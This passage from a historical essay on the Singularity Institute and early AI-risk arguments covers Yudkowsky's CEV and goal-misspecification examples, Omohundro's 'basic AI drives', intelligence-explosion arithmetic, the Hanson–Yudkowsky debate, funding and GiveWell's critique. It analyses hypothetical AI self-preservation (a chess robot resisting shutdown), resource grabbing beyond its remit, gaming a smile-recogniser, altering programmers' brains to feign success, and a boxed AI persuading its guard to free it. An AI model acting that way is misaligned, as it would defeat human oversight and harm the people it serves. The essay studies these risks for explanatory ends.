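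Yudkowsky gave no algorithm. In principle, the AI would model every mind and its dealings with others, but he thought a statistical estimate might be enough. The AI might be 99 per cent confident, for example, that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would agree with some proposal. Another difficulty was that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person, whom the AI would create and then delete. He hoped rougher models would do, but feared they might bias the answer.

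CEV therefore needs an AI that already understands people very well and can be trusted to carry out a complicated instruction. The proposal describes a use for such an AI but does not help much in building one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restated CEV as something to attempt only if its builders were extremely confident that they could give an AI complicated goals.

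Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it, though he added that it was still close to right. He had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one. His rules about how much agreement the AI needed might belong only in the pleasant future, because in the initial dynamic they could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

### Minds unlike ours

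CEV was an answer for people who already believed a superintelligence needed carefully chosen goals. Yudkowsky made the case to everybody else in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He drafted it in 2006, and it appeared as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). When he announced it on a mailing list, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*.

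Yudkowsky (2006) opened the draft by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He argued that they imagine a mind like their own, often without noticing. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who told people stories about a computer called Uncomp whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they still tended to describe Uncomp as if it had human limits. They did this even more with God, although they said they believed God could be everywhere at once.

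Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, on which humans are one tiny dot. Two AIs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He concluded that nobody can predict what "AIs" in general will want.

This argument supports uncertainty rather than a forecast of disaster, because engineers will not pick at random from all possible minds. Yudkowsky warned against inferring what an AI would do from what it could do, an error he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that does not mean the future will be full of them. "AI could kill us, so it will" and "AI could cure diseases, so it will" make the same mistake. He thought the useful task was to choose one particular design whose good effects somebody could justify in advance.

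A common objection was that an AI able to rewrite its own code could remove any constraint. Yudkowsky pointed out that being able to change a goal is not a reason to change it. For example, he said, he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently wants people to live.

An AI could still change its goal by accident. He compared preventing this to designing computer chips, where engineers guide a program through a formal proof that a chip with 155 million transistors works correctly. An AI might similarly prove that each new version of itself kept the old goal. The comparison is incomplete because engineers can state exactly what it means for a chip to multiply correctly, while nobody could state what it means for an AI to be good for people.

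### Intelligence as power

Yudkowsky thought the word "intelligence" misled people by making them think of a professor who is good at chess but socially awkward. He used it for the general ability that separates humans from other animals, which includes persuasion, planning and social skill. A village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale that starts with an amoeba. People needed intelligence to invent guns, so he rejected the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun.

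Yudkowsky described intelligence as the power to steer the future towards a target. If a friend drives you to the airport in an unfamiliar city, you cannot predict the turns but you can predict where you will end up. A weaker chess player likewise cannot foresee a stronger opponent's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. This makes it hard to list the ways a superintelligence might defeat its makers, since anyone who could list its best plans could plan as well as it does. Yudkowsky had also played a confined AI in role-plays, and sometimes persuaded the person guarding it to let it out.

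The comparison with animals probably exaggerates what one new mind could do alone. A single human without tools or teaching is not very powerful. People built guns and skyscrapers by accumulating knowledge over thousands of years and dividing the work among millions. An AI could start with much of that knowledge, but it might still depend on factories and experiments run by people.

Yudkowsky saw AI as a potential remedy as well as a threat. He included "positive" in the chapter's title because a friendly superintelligence might remove the other dangers described in the book. He therefore thought that people who underestimate intelligence neglect both the worst danger and what may be their best hope.

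### Technical and philosophical failure

The chapter distinguishes two ways a well-meant project could go wrong. In a philosophical failure, the programmers try to build the wrong thing, so they help nobody even if they succeed. In a technical failure, the code does not do what the programmers think it does.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an AI with the goal of establishing communism. The programmer wants people to be happy and believes that communism will make them so, which is a factual prediction that may be false. If it is, an AI with the goal of making people happier could discover the error and change its plans, but an AI with the goal of establishing communism would have no reason to. Much the same applies to any other political system that a programmer favours.

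To illustrate technical failure, Yudkowsky told a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then found that the network did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report and warned that the story might be apocryphal, but people who train neural networks do encounter this kind of mistake.

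He applied the lesson to a proposal Hibbard made in 2001. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and gestures, and engineers would build the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values. While a machine with these values was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it could rearrange matter, it could make countless tiny pictures of smiling faces, which the recogniser might score just as highly. Years of good behaviour would not have revealed this danger, because the machine would not have been able to make the pictures before.

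Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence might know what its makers meant and not care, because its goal comes from the recogniser and not from their intentions. Programmers could try to make it care about those intentions, but they would have to define that goal too. If they defined success as their own satisfaction with the code, the AI might alter their brains until they were satisfied.

Hibbard objected that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. He also pointed to a newer design, in which people's expressions of agreement would keep teaching the machine what counts as happiness. This is an improvement because people could correct the recogniser's mistakes, but it works only as long as the machine does not prevent this and cannot produce the signs of agreement some other way. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against a measure that engineers set early and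 then give to a much more capable system.

He admitted that the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Someone who asks an AI for smiles may have chosen the wrong goal, or chosen the right one and written it down badly.

Correcting one bad measure at a time might not be enough, because people care about so many things. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wrote human values as a sum,

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …,

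where x is an outcome and each term stands for one of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. If programmers copy only the first ten terms, the AI will give up any amount of the others for a small gain in those ten. Suppose, to use invented scores, that one future has 10 points of safety and none of liberty, and another has 9 of each. People who value both equally prefer the second future by 18 points to 10. An AI that knows only about safety picks the first.

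Yudkowsky acknowledged that real people do not have neat utility functions. The argument also applies mainly to an AI that can search very widely, because a weaker one might never find the extreme outcomes in which the missing terms matter. In his 2011 conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, he used the argument against proposals to control a superintelligence with one simple principle. He recommended instead that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the starting point for any further refinement.

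### Why a chess robot might resist its owner

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour, not only a badly worded or grandiose goal like those in these examples. Omohundro, who worked at a company called Self-Aware Systems, presented the paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis in March 2008. By "drives" he meant tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

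*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his presentation, uses the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. More computers, energy and time would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process. It would also want to improve its own software, since a better algorithm would help in every later game. Omohundro thought that barriers against self-improvement would probably fail, because the robot would treat them as problems to solve.

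Yudkowsky had made a similar point about matter and computing hardware in 2001. Omohundro supported it with economic theory. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a place it prefers. Starting in Chicago, it pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and ends up where it began with $30 less. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that never wastes its resources in this way behaves as if it chose the action with the highest total value, after weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to find and remove such flaws in itself until it came close to this ideal.

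Omohundro argued that an AI would protect its values, a tendency that Yudkowsky had also described in 2001. Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. For example, an AI might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show the change to its enemies so that they would believe its threats. He credited this example to Carl Shulman, who later worked with the Singularity Institute.

The theorem establishes only that a consistent agent has some set of values, which is too weak for the argument because an agent that values being switched off on request can also be consistent. The drive to survive comes from the particular goal. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, and resisting its owner has a 1 per cent chance of success. Resistance then gains it an expected 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 games, so the robot will resist if it would lose fewer than ten games by doing so. If it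 cares only about winning the present game, it loses nothing when its owner switches it off afterwards. Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for agents that have open-ended goals, plan ahead and understand that they can be switched off.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of positions and moves it searches. Running the program on a more powerful computer would not make it consider its off switch, because the switch is not part of that set. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was discussing a system that pursues its goal by acting in the world. The objection therefore mostly shows that a narrow program can be safe in a way that a general one may not be.

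*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examined four possible weaknesses in the theory, including the "messy case of human motivations". Humans are intelligent, yet they often change their values and sometimes give up their lives for others. An AI's motivations might be equally messy. That makes the drives less certain but does not give engineers a reliable way to remove them.

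Omohundro had expected listeners to agree that this was a problem and start designing safer systems. He recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that some instead stood up red-faced and screamed at him. He thought the logic was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends.

### The reactor comparison

A chess robot that resists its owner is a serious danger only if it is stronger than the people trying to stop it. Yudkowsky argued that an AI might gain that strength suddenly, even after decades of slow research. He drew an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court in Chicago in 1942. Nine years earlier, Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

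The team stacked graphite and uranium in layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The important number is k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron leads to. Each layer raised k a little, and Fermi calculated that it would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December the physicists slowly withdrew the last control rod. The radiation rose and levelled off several times, then kept rising.

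Yudkowsky asked readers to think of one improvement to an AI as leading to k further improvements. If k is below 1, the total from a single improvement, including the first, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

With k = 0.9994, this comes to 1 / 0.0006, or about 1,667. With k = 1.0006, each term is larger than the one before, so the total grows without limit. A change in k of about 0.12 per cent determines whether the process dies out. Steady research could therefore produce modest results for years and then, after one more ordinary step, very different ones.

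The speed of the growth depends on how long each round takes, which the arithmetic does not specify. At k = 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles only after about 1,156 rounds. That is just under two minutes if a round takes a tenth of a second, but 96 years if each round requires a month of experiments. An AI that could improve itself by thinking alone might get through its rounds very quickly, but one that had to train new systems or build new chips would be much slower.

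The value of k might also change. Suppose the first improvement leads to 1.5 more, but k falls by 10% each round because ideas get harder to find. The number of improvements per round peaks in the fourth round, at about 2.7 times the original, and then declines until the process dies out, even though k started well above the critical point.

Reactors also show what a good theory can do. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the pile would have exploded if k, the neutron multiplication factor, had risen about 0.65 per cent further. Fermi's team had worked out the rules in advance and knew where to stop. AI researchers had no comparable way to calculate an equivalent of k for AI, let alone to predict which improvement would push it past 1.

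Yudkowsky's other evidence came from evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. He inferred that a small change in a mind's design can make a huge difference to what it achieves. The example can also support a prediction of slower change, because humans built skyscrapers tens of thousands of years after their brains evolved.

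In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the institute's case, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute existed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Its priorities depended heavily on whether such an explosion would begin in one project or spread through the whole economy.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local growth

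In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They agreed that machines would probably surpass people one day and that growth could then become extremely fast by present standards. They disagreed about whether one AI could get so far ahead of everyone else that its goals alone would determine the future.

Yudkowsky thought one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. He expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter more than a large stock of detailed knowledge, so a small team might find the last missing piece. Its AI could then improve itself and acquire more hardware. Other projects would have little chance to catch up, because this might take weeks or even hours, and parts made for one kind of mind might not work in another.

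Hanson started from economic history. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry. He thought another change of this size was plausible and that machine intelligence might cause it, cutting the doubling time to weeks or months. But no single farm or factory had taken over the world in the earlier transitions, because others copied the leaders' methods or traded with them. He expected AI to consist of many useful parts that companies would buy, sell and share, so a project that kept everything to itself would fall behind those that followed common standards.

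Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to test general concepts on familiar cases, where there is plenty of data, before applying them to a distant future. Economists had done this with their theories of growth, but nobody had done it with Yudkowsky's idea of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky answered that the few past transitions fit too many theories to settle the matter, and that none involved a mind that could redesign itself. Both criticisms are fair. The historical record Hanson relied on is the better evidence about how inventions usually spread, but it is weak evidence about an invention that takes over the work of inventing.

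If Yudkowsky was right, almost everything depends on the goals of the first such AI, and the institute was right to concentrate on them. On Hanson's view, the first AI matters much less, and property, law and competition would continue to restrain any one machine. Gradual growth might still be unsafe for people, because many AIs trading mainly with one another could leave humans with little influence even if no single machine seized power.

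The debate ended without agreement. Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down how much further improvement it expects from a given investment in intelligence, so that historical data could prove it wrong. In a simple version, ability I grows at a rate of c × Iʳ, where c is a constant and r measures the returns. Suppose ability starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year:

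| Returns | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 (diminishing) | 1.21 | 1.56 | 2.25 |
| r = 1 (constant) | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| r = 2 (increasing) | 1.25 | 2.00 | no limit |

After two years the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart. By the time the data clearly favoured increasing returns, there might be little time left to respond.

By 2026, neither man had proved fully right. Much as Hanson expected, several companies have systems of broadly similar ability, sell them to the rest of the economy and quickly learn from one another. No project has suddenly moved far ahead of the others. But the leading systems are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they are general systems that a few companies train as a whole, rather than collections of specialised parts from many suppliers.

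These systems also help write the software for their successors, so part of the feedback loop now exists. Faster progress alone would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because the companies have also been spending far more on chips and researchers. The test is how much progress would continue if that spending stopped growing and only the AI kept improving.

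## Donors, conferences and recruits, 2004 to 2012

The Singularity Institute had no university to pay salaries, supply students or give it a reputation. From 2004 it came to rely instead on a few rich donors for money, an annual conference for attention, and a blog about clear thinking for recruits.

### From the founders' money to Peter Thiel's

The usual account is that Brian and Sabine Atkins, who founded the institute with Yudkowsky, paid for its first few years. The amount is hard to establish. Neither name appears in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, but that list includes only people who have given $5,000 or more and want recognition.

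A LessWrong user who was deciding whether to donate reviewed the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI* (2011). In the early years the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. Because he was also an officer, the forms noted that these grants used no public funds. The money therefore probably came from insiders, which fits the usual account but does not prove it.

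By either route the sums were small. At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000.

Yudkowsky had been asking for an executive director, and Tyler Emerson took the job in March 2004. In April, Michael Anissimov, a volunteer well known among transhumanists, became advocacy director. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, which put it among technology companies and the people who had made money from them.

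The first large fundraising campaign followed within a year. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched up to $100,000 in donations between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. He joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the campaign closed. If other donors gave enough to use the whole match, the campaign raised $200,000, about six times what the institute had owned at the end of 2004.

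Donation income rose steadily up to 2009 but came from very few people. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, and these three gifts made up most of that year's donations. *SIAI* reports that its author had expected to find many small donors and concluded that he "must have been out to lunch".

Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, and Edwin Evans funded the next large donation-matching campaign, which matched up to $125,000 between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011. MIRI now credits the Thiel Foundation with a total of $1,627,000 and Tallinn with slightly more, although Tallinn's figure includes later gifts and matching funds. The Thiel Foundation's total is almost exactly the institute's income for 2012.

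### Income and staff

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to a tax filing for every year since 2000, but comparable yearly figures are easy to find only from 2010. The figures in the table come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* and are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $915,000 | $946,000 | $1,634,000 |
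| Donations | $756,000 | $664,000 | $1,006,000 |
| Income from programmes | $159,000 | $282,000 | $295,000 |
| Total spending | $645,000 | $956,000 | $1,314,000 |
| Pay of officers | $201,000 | $294,000 | $240,000 |
| Other wages | $0 | $27,000 | $189,000 |

The jump in 2012 exaggerates the growth in support, because that year's income includes $332,000 from selling assets. Donations alone rose by about half.

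ProPublica gives no staff numbers for these years, but judging by its wages, the institute seems to have had few employees. In 2010 it paid salaries only to its officers. Other wages came to $27,000 in 2011, enough for roughly one junior employee, and were not enough for several until 2012. These figures exclude contractors, interns and unpaid visitors, who did much of the work.

Very little of this effort went into designing an AI. In a comment on *SIAI*, somebody who knew the institute described the AI work of Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff as a separate "box" from the conference, the fellowships and everything else. Donations in 2010 mostly paid for talking about the problem and looking for people who might solve it.

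At the end of 2011 the institute had net assets of about $430,000, enough for five and a half months at that year's rate of spending. Losing one or two large donors would have forced it to cut back quickly.

Those donors also had formal power. The board's membership changed after a former contractor stole $118,803 in 2009, and by 2011 three major donors held a majority of its five seats. The other two members were Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, who had become president in February 2009. None of the tax filings shows a donor using that majority to change the research, but such a disagreement would not normally appear in them. Donors also supported Vassar's next venture. In 2012 he left to start MetaMed, a company that offered wealthy patients personalised medical research, with Tallinn and $500,000 from Thiel.

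### The Singularity Summits

The institute, together with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The one-day event was free. Bostrom, Drexler and Yudkowsky spoke, as did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Later Summits, in San Francisco, San Jose and New York, usually lasted two days. Their speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the magician James Randi.

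Attendance is harder to establish than the guest list. Klein (2008) told the SL4 list in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* that registration for that year's event in San Jose would stop at 500. The 2010 Summit was reportedly the largest up to then. *SIAI* puts the online audience for the recordings in the hundreds of thousands, but watching one talk online shows much less interest than travelling to San Jose.

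The institute began charging for Summit tickets and accepting sponsors in 2008. In 2010 the Summit made a surplus, so it could bring in publicity without using up donations. The Summit provided all of the institute's programme income then, including the $159,000 for 2010, though most of that would have gone on running the event.

Nobody seems to have counted how much of the conference programme concerned the danger from AI, but the list of speakers for 2009 gives a rough idea. Four of the 24 worked for the institute. Yudkowsky spoke about cognitive biases and "giant risks", and Anna Salamon gave two talks, one of them on how to shape an intelligence explosion. Goertzel discussed ways to reach a beneficial AI through virtual pets and robot children. The other twenty included an anaesthetist with a theory of consciousness, a campaigner against ageing and the founder of a software company, though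 some of the twenty may also have mentioned the risks. The theme in 2008 was "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership", and the main attractions were Kurzweil, who updated his predictions, and Intel's chief technology officer, who discussed whether the Singularity was plausible.

*The Singularity Wars*, a short history by a supporter who had followed the institute since 2005, calls the Summit "always off-topic". Famous guests talked about whatever interested them, and their presence implied that the institute was serious, even if they did not share its views. Kurzweil used "Singularity" to mean accelerating technical change, while Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with the intelligence explosion. Someone who came to hear Kurzweil could easily leave believing that the institute existed to celebrate new technology.

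Kurzweil appeared on the list of directors for several years, but a commenter who had read the minutes wrote that there had been a misunderstanding with Emerson, and that Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of that time.

In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell told the institute that many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for instance as Summit speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out (Open Philanthropy, 2011). He was right that a speaker's presence is weak evidence that the institute's arguments are sound. The Summit was more useful as a place to meet people. Two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke in 2010, and Tallinn spoke in 2011 and 2012.

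By the end of 2012 the institute had decided it could do without the event, and sold it. One supporter was delighted, and said it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the institute.

### Why an AI institute taught reasoning

Yudkowsky had planned since 2003 to attract talented people with a book about rationality, but he wrote most of it as blog posts. In November 2006 Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about people's systematic mistakes in thinking, and Yudkowsky wrote extensively for it. In February 2009 he moved to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and readers voted on what they read. He finished the main series, known as the Sequences, that April.

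According to a comment under *The Singularity Wars*, Yudkowsky, the institute's main researcher, had not found or produced enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways" through his writing about technology. He therefore set out to gather people who cared about thinking well, and returned to AI once there were enough of them.

This reflected the institute's belief that events might never correct a bad theory of superintelligence, or might do so only once, whereas an engineer with a bad theory of bridges will eventually see a bridge fall down. Researchers would therefore have to notice their own mistakes by reasoning alone, and the institute thought that untrained people were bad at this.

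Forecasts offer a simple example. Suppose a story about the future has five steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

so it is probably false. Yet adding plausible details tends to make a story more convincing, because people can picture it better. This mistake can make someone too frightened of AI or too relaxed about it. A person who believes that AI will be safe because companies will notice the problem, agree on a solution and then apply it correctly is also telling a story with several steps.

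The institute tried to apply the lesson to its own work. In July 2009, Salamon, Anissimov and others presented a paper urging futurists to replace storytelling with probability distributions. In October the institute launched The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors entered their own estimates about future technology and saw what those estimates implied when combined. Such a tool can show people that their beliefs are inconsistent, but its results are no more reliable than the guesses they enter.

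Recruits could then work at the institute through a summer internship, started in 2008, or the Visiting Fellows programme, added in 2009. Fellows stayed for several weeks, worked on papers and talks about AI or rationality, and got to know the staff. The programme let the institute try out possible researchers at little expense and gave students one of very few ways to spend time on the subject.

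Yudkowsky's most popular piece of teaching was the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began publishing online, a chapter at a time, in February 2010. Its Harry knows about experiments and cognitive biases before he reaches wizard school, and tries to study magic scientifically. The story hardly mentions AI, so it could reach people who would never have read a paper on Friendly AI.

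By 2011 the institute was teaching rationality in person as well as online, through "boot camps". In May 2012 it announced that its Rationality Group had become the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which would offer training in reasoning. CFAR separated from the institute later that year.

### How well the teaching worked

The rationality writing clearly had some effect on recruitment. Many of the visiting fellows had first come across the institute through LessWrong, and surveys later found that at least four of its major donors in 2013 had first heard of it through the Harry Potter story. The supporter who wrote *The Singularity Wars* had doubted that the institute needed another way to find people, because he had stumbled on its website in 2005, but he came to accept that the rationality writing worked much better.

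The fellows also wrote papers. In 2009 Carl Shulman presented one on arms control and intelligence explosions at a European conference on computing and philosophy. He co-wrote two more for its Asia-Pacific counterpart, one with Henrik Jonsson and one with Nick Tarleton. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote a mathematical paper on when an idealised AI can calculate the expected value of its actions. Some stayed for a long time, and ProPublica lists Tarleton among the better-paid employees in 2018 and 2019.

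This is evidence that the essays attracted capable people who were willing to work on the problem. There is little evidence that the essays made them better at reasoning. People who enjoy hundreds of posts about probability and bias probably reasoned fairly carefully before they started. Measuring the essays' effect would require comparing readers with similar people who had not read them, and the institute's records contain no such comparison. Good reasoning about the distant future also did not obviously carry over to ordinary business. After the theft, one critic on LessWrong pointed out that the institute was offering a general method for thinking well but had failed to protect itself from a very common crime.

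It is also hard to judge how much the institute lost by working on rationality, which took up much of its effort, and especially Yudkowsky's, from 2008. *The Singularity Wars* praises this work as a way to find people but calls it a distraction from AI risk. That criticism would be fair if Yudkowsky could otherwise have made progress on the technical problem in those years. But he had few colleagues and little money to hire more, and he believed nobody yet knew how to begin. The novel and the Sequences helped bring in both people and money. The AI writing alone had also attracted useful people, including the donor Edwin Evans, but not enough of them.

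This method of recruitment made the recruits' agreement with the institute poor evidence that it was right. According to the comment that explained Yudkowsky's plan, he wanted readers who could see that human values are complicated and that a future which captures only some of them could be worthless. This was one of the institute's main conclusions about AI. If a teacher counts agreement with a conclusion as a sign of good thinking, the students he judges best will tend to agree with him whether or not the conclusion is true.

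### Whether the believers and the donors chose the risk

Some later critics have argued that this history should make people suspicious of the whole idea of existential risk from AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group together transhumanism, Extropianism, rationalism, effective altruism and several related movements. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they share a hope of reaching utopia through artificial general intelligence. In their view, rich supporters have funded both the race to build such machines and safety research that draws attention away from the people AI already harms.

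The institute began as an attempt to build a superintelligence, and a handful of technology investors kept it going. Its founders came out of the Extropian and Foresight circles, which influenced what dangers seemed urgent. Few people outside those circles shared Yudkowsky's fear in 2000 of a war fought with nanotechnology.

Bostrom's definition of an existential risk also contains a value judgement, because it includes permanently stunted survival as well as extinction. Someone who hopes that humanity will spread through space and redesign itself may regard a stable, modest civilisation as a catastrophe, while others may think it a perfectly good outcome. This part of the definition depends on transhumanist ideas, or something like them, whereas a machine that kills everybody is a disaster on nearly any set of values.

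The worry about AI predates Thiel's support, so donors did not create it. Turing, Good and Wiener had warned about intelligent machines decades earlier, with no connection to the Extropians or Silicon Valley. In 2001 Yudkowsky described an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware, and in late 2002, by his own account, he gave up his plan to build an AI quickly. Thiel began matching donations three years later. Donors may well be the reason an organisation devoted to the worry survived. With $32,000 in the bank, the institute could have closed in 2005, and a group with a different worry and no rich supporters might have done so.

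The institute probably also took little away from other work on AI in these years. Its budget in 2010 was less than a million dollars, and most of that came from people particularly interested in its subject. The criticism applies more strongly to the much larger sums that donors and companies spent later.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) make a more sociological argument in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share moral convictions and ways of judging claims. Online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions help sustain it, so that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They write mainly about the later field, but LessWrong and the fellows programme were early examples of this pattern.

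Suppose 1,000 people read the argument that AI could destroy humanity, and 50 find it convincing. If 40 of those 50 join the community, along with 10 others who just like the discussions, 80 per cent of the members believe the argument, compared with 5 per cent of those who read it. A visitor who saw only the members would greatly overestimate how persuasive the argument is.

The usual reply is that an argument's origin does not settle whether it is true. An AI that pursues an open-ended goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, whoever points this out. Believers select themselves in most fields too, and few people keep studying string theory for decades after deciding that it is wrong. People from the same circles as Yudkowsky also disagreed with him. Hanson and Goertzel both thought he was wrong about how suddenly the danger would arrive or how likely it was.

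That reply works well for the parts of the case that anyone can check step by step, such as Omohundro's reasoning about goals. It works less well for estimates of how fast an AI would improve or how probable a catastrophe is, because the reader has to rely partly on the judgement of whoever made them. It therefore matters that the people making these estimates learned from the same essays, worked in the same office and depended on the same few donors.

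## GiveWell's critique and the reorganisation of 2011 to 2013

In 2011 outsiders could learn a lot about how the Singularity Institute spent its money, but very little about whether the spending made anyone safer. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell advised donors not to support the institute. By then its new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had begun to change how it worked.

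### What a donor could check in 2011

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and some of his colleagues. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, president Michael Vassar $60,000, chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000, and Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Fellows got room and board, and a few people also got $1,500 a month.

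The notes also list what everyone was working on. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books on rationality. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, and two others were preparing work for a conference on general AI. The fellows were trying to model Friendliness and thinking about why nobody has seen signs of aliens. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on diet and similar subjects, partly to show that judging evidence is a skill.

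The interviewees roughly estimated costs at $500,000 a year and income at $500,000 to $700,000, which was low compared with the tax filing for 2010. The outside review *SIAI* found an error of about $70,000 in the 2005 filing but could account for the money. It also reported a surplus in every year except 2008.

A donor could also read the institute's papers or try its forecasting website, The Uncertain Future. The site used a visitor's guesses to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, but nobody would know for decades whether the estimate was right.

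Nobody could check whether any of this work made a catastrophe less likely, so Karnofsky looked for indirect evidence, such as patents, publications or commercial products. He suggested that people with unusual insight into AI should be able to produce something harmless and useful, like better speech recognition or translation. The interviewees answered that publishing general knowledge about building AI could be dangerous. This is a coherent reason for secrecy, but a donor would have no way to tell whether a secretive group knew anything valuable.

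They also said that the institute had often changed direction. Their example was the programming language Flare, which they thought could have been impressive if Yudkowsky had not decided that it was the wrong problem to solve. This explanation is second-hand and came eight years after Flare was cancelled, but the institute's other records contain little about the reason.

### The theft

The $118,803 stolen in 2009 was 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080. Vassar emailed supporters that December to say that the institute had trusted somebody who took advantage of it, and that pending legal action limited what he could tell them. More than a year later the case was still in the criminal courts, and the institute had not recovered most of the money.

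Someone involved later said the board reported the theft even though it expected the news to put donors off. One reason it did so was that embezzlers often move from charity to charity because their victims keep quiet. The board deserves some credit for reporting it, although Karnofsky still could not find a satisfactory public account of what had happened.

The institute fixed the most obvious weakness early. It hired Willey in December 2009, and she was largely responsible for consolidating its bank accounts and having three or four people check them regularly.

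### Karnofsky's exchange with Jaan Tallinn

GiveWell (2010) had already published Karnofsky's view that the institute was not "a strong opportunity for a donor to accomplish good", along with his promise to learn more. In the 2011 interview, the institute's staff mentioned Tallinn, who had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had not found one. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

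Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011 and exchanged emails until late June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. In the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), they disagree mainly about whether anyone could do useful work so early. Tallinn thought the chance of people dying in an AI disaster was at least 10 per cent and compared the institute's research to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. The work seemed to Karnofsky like trying to design Facebook before the Internet existed.

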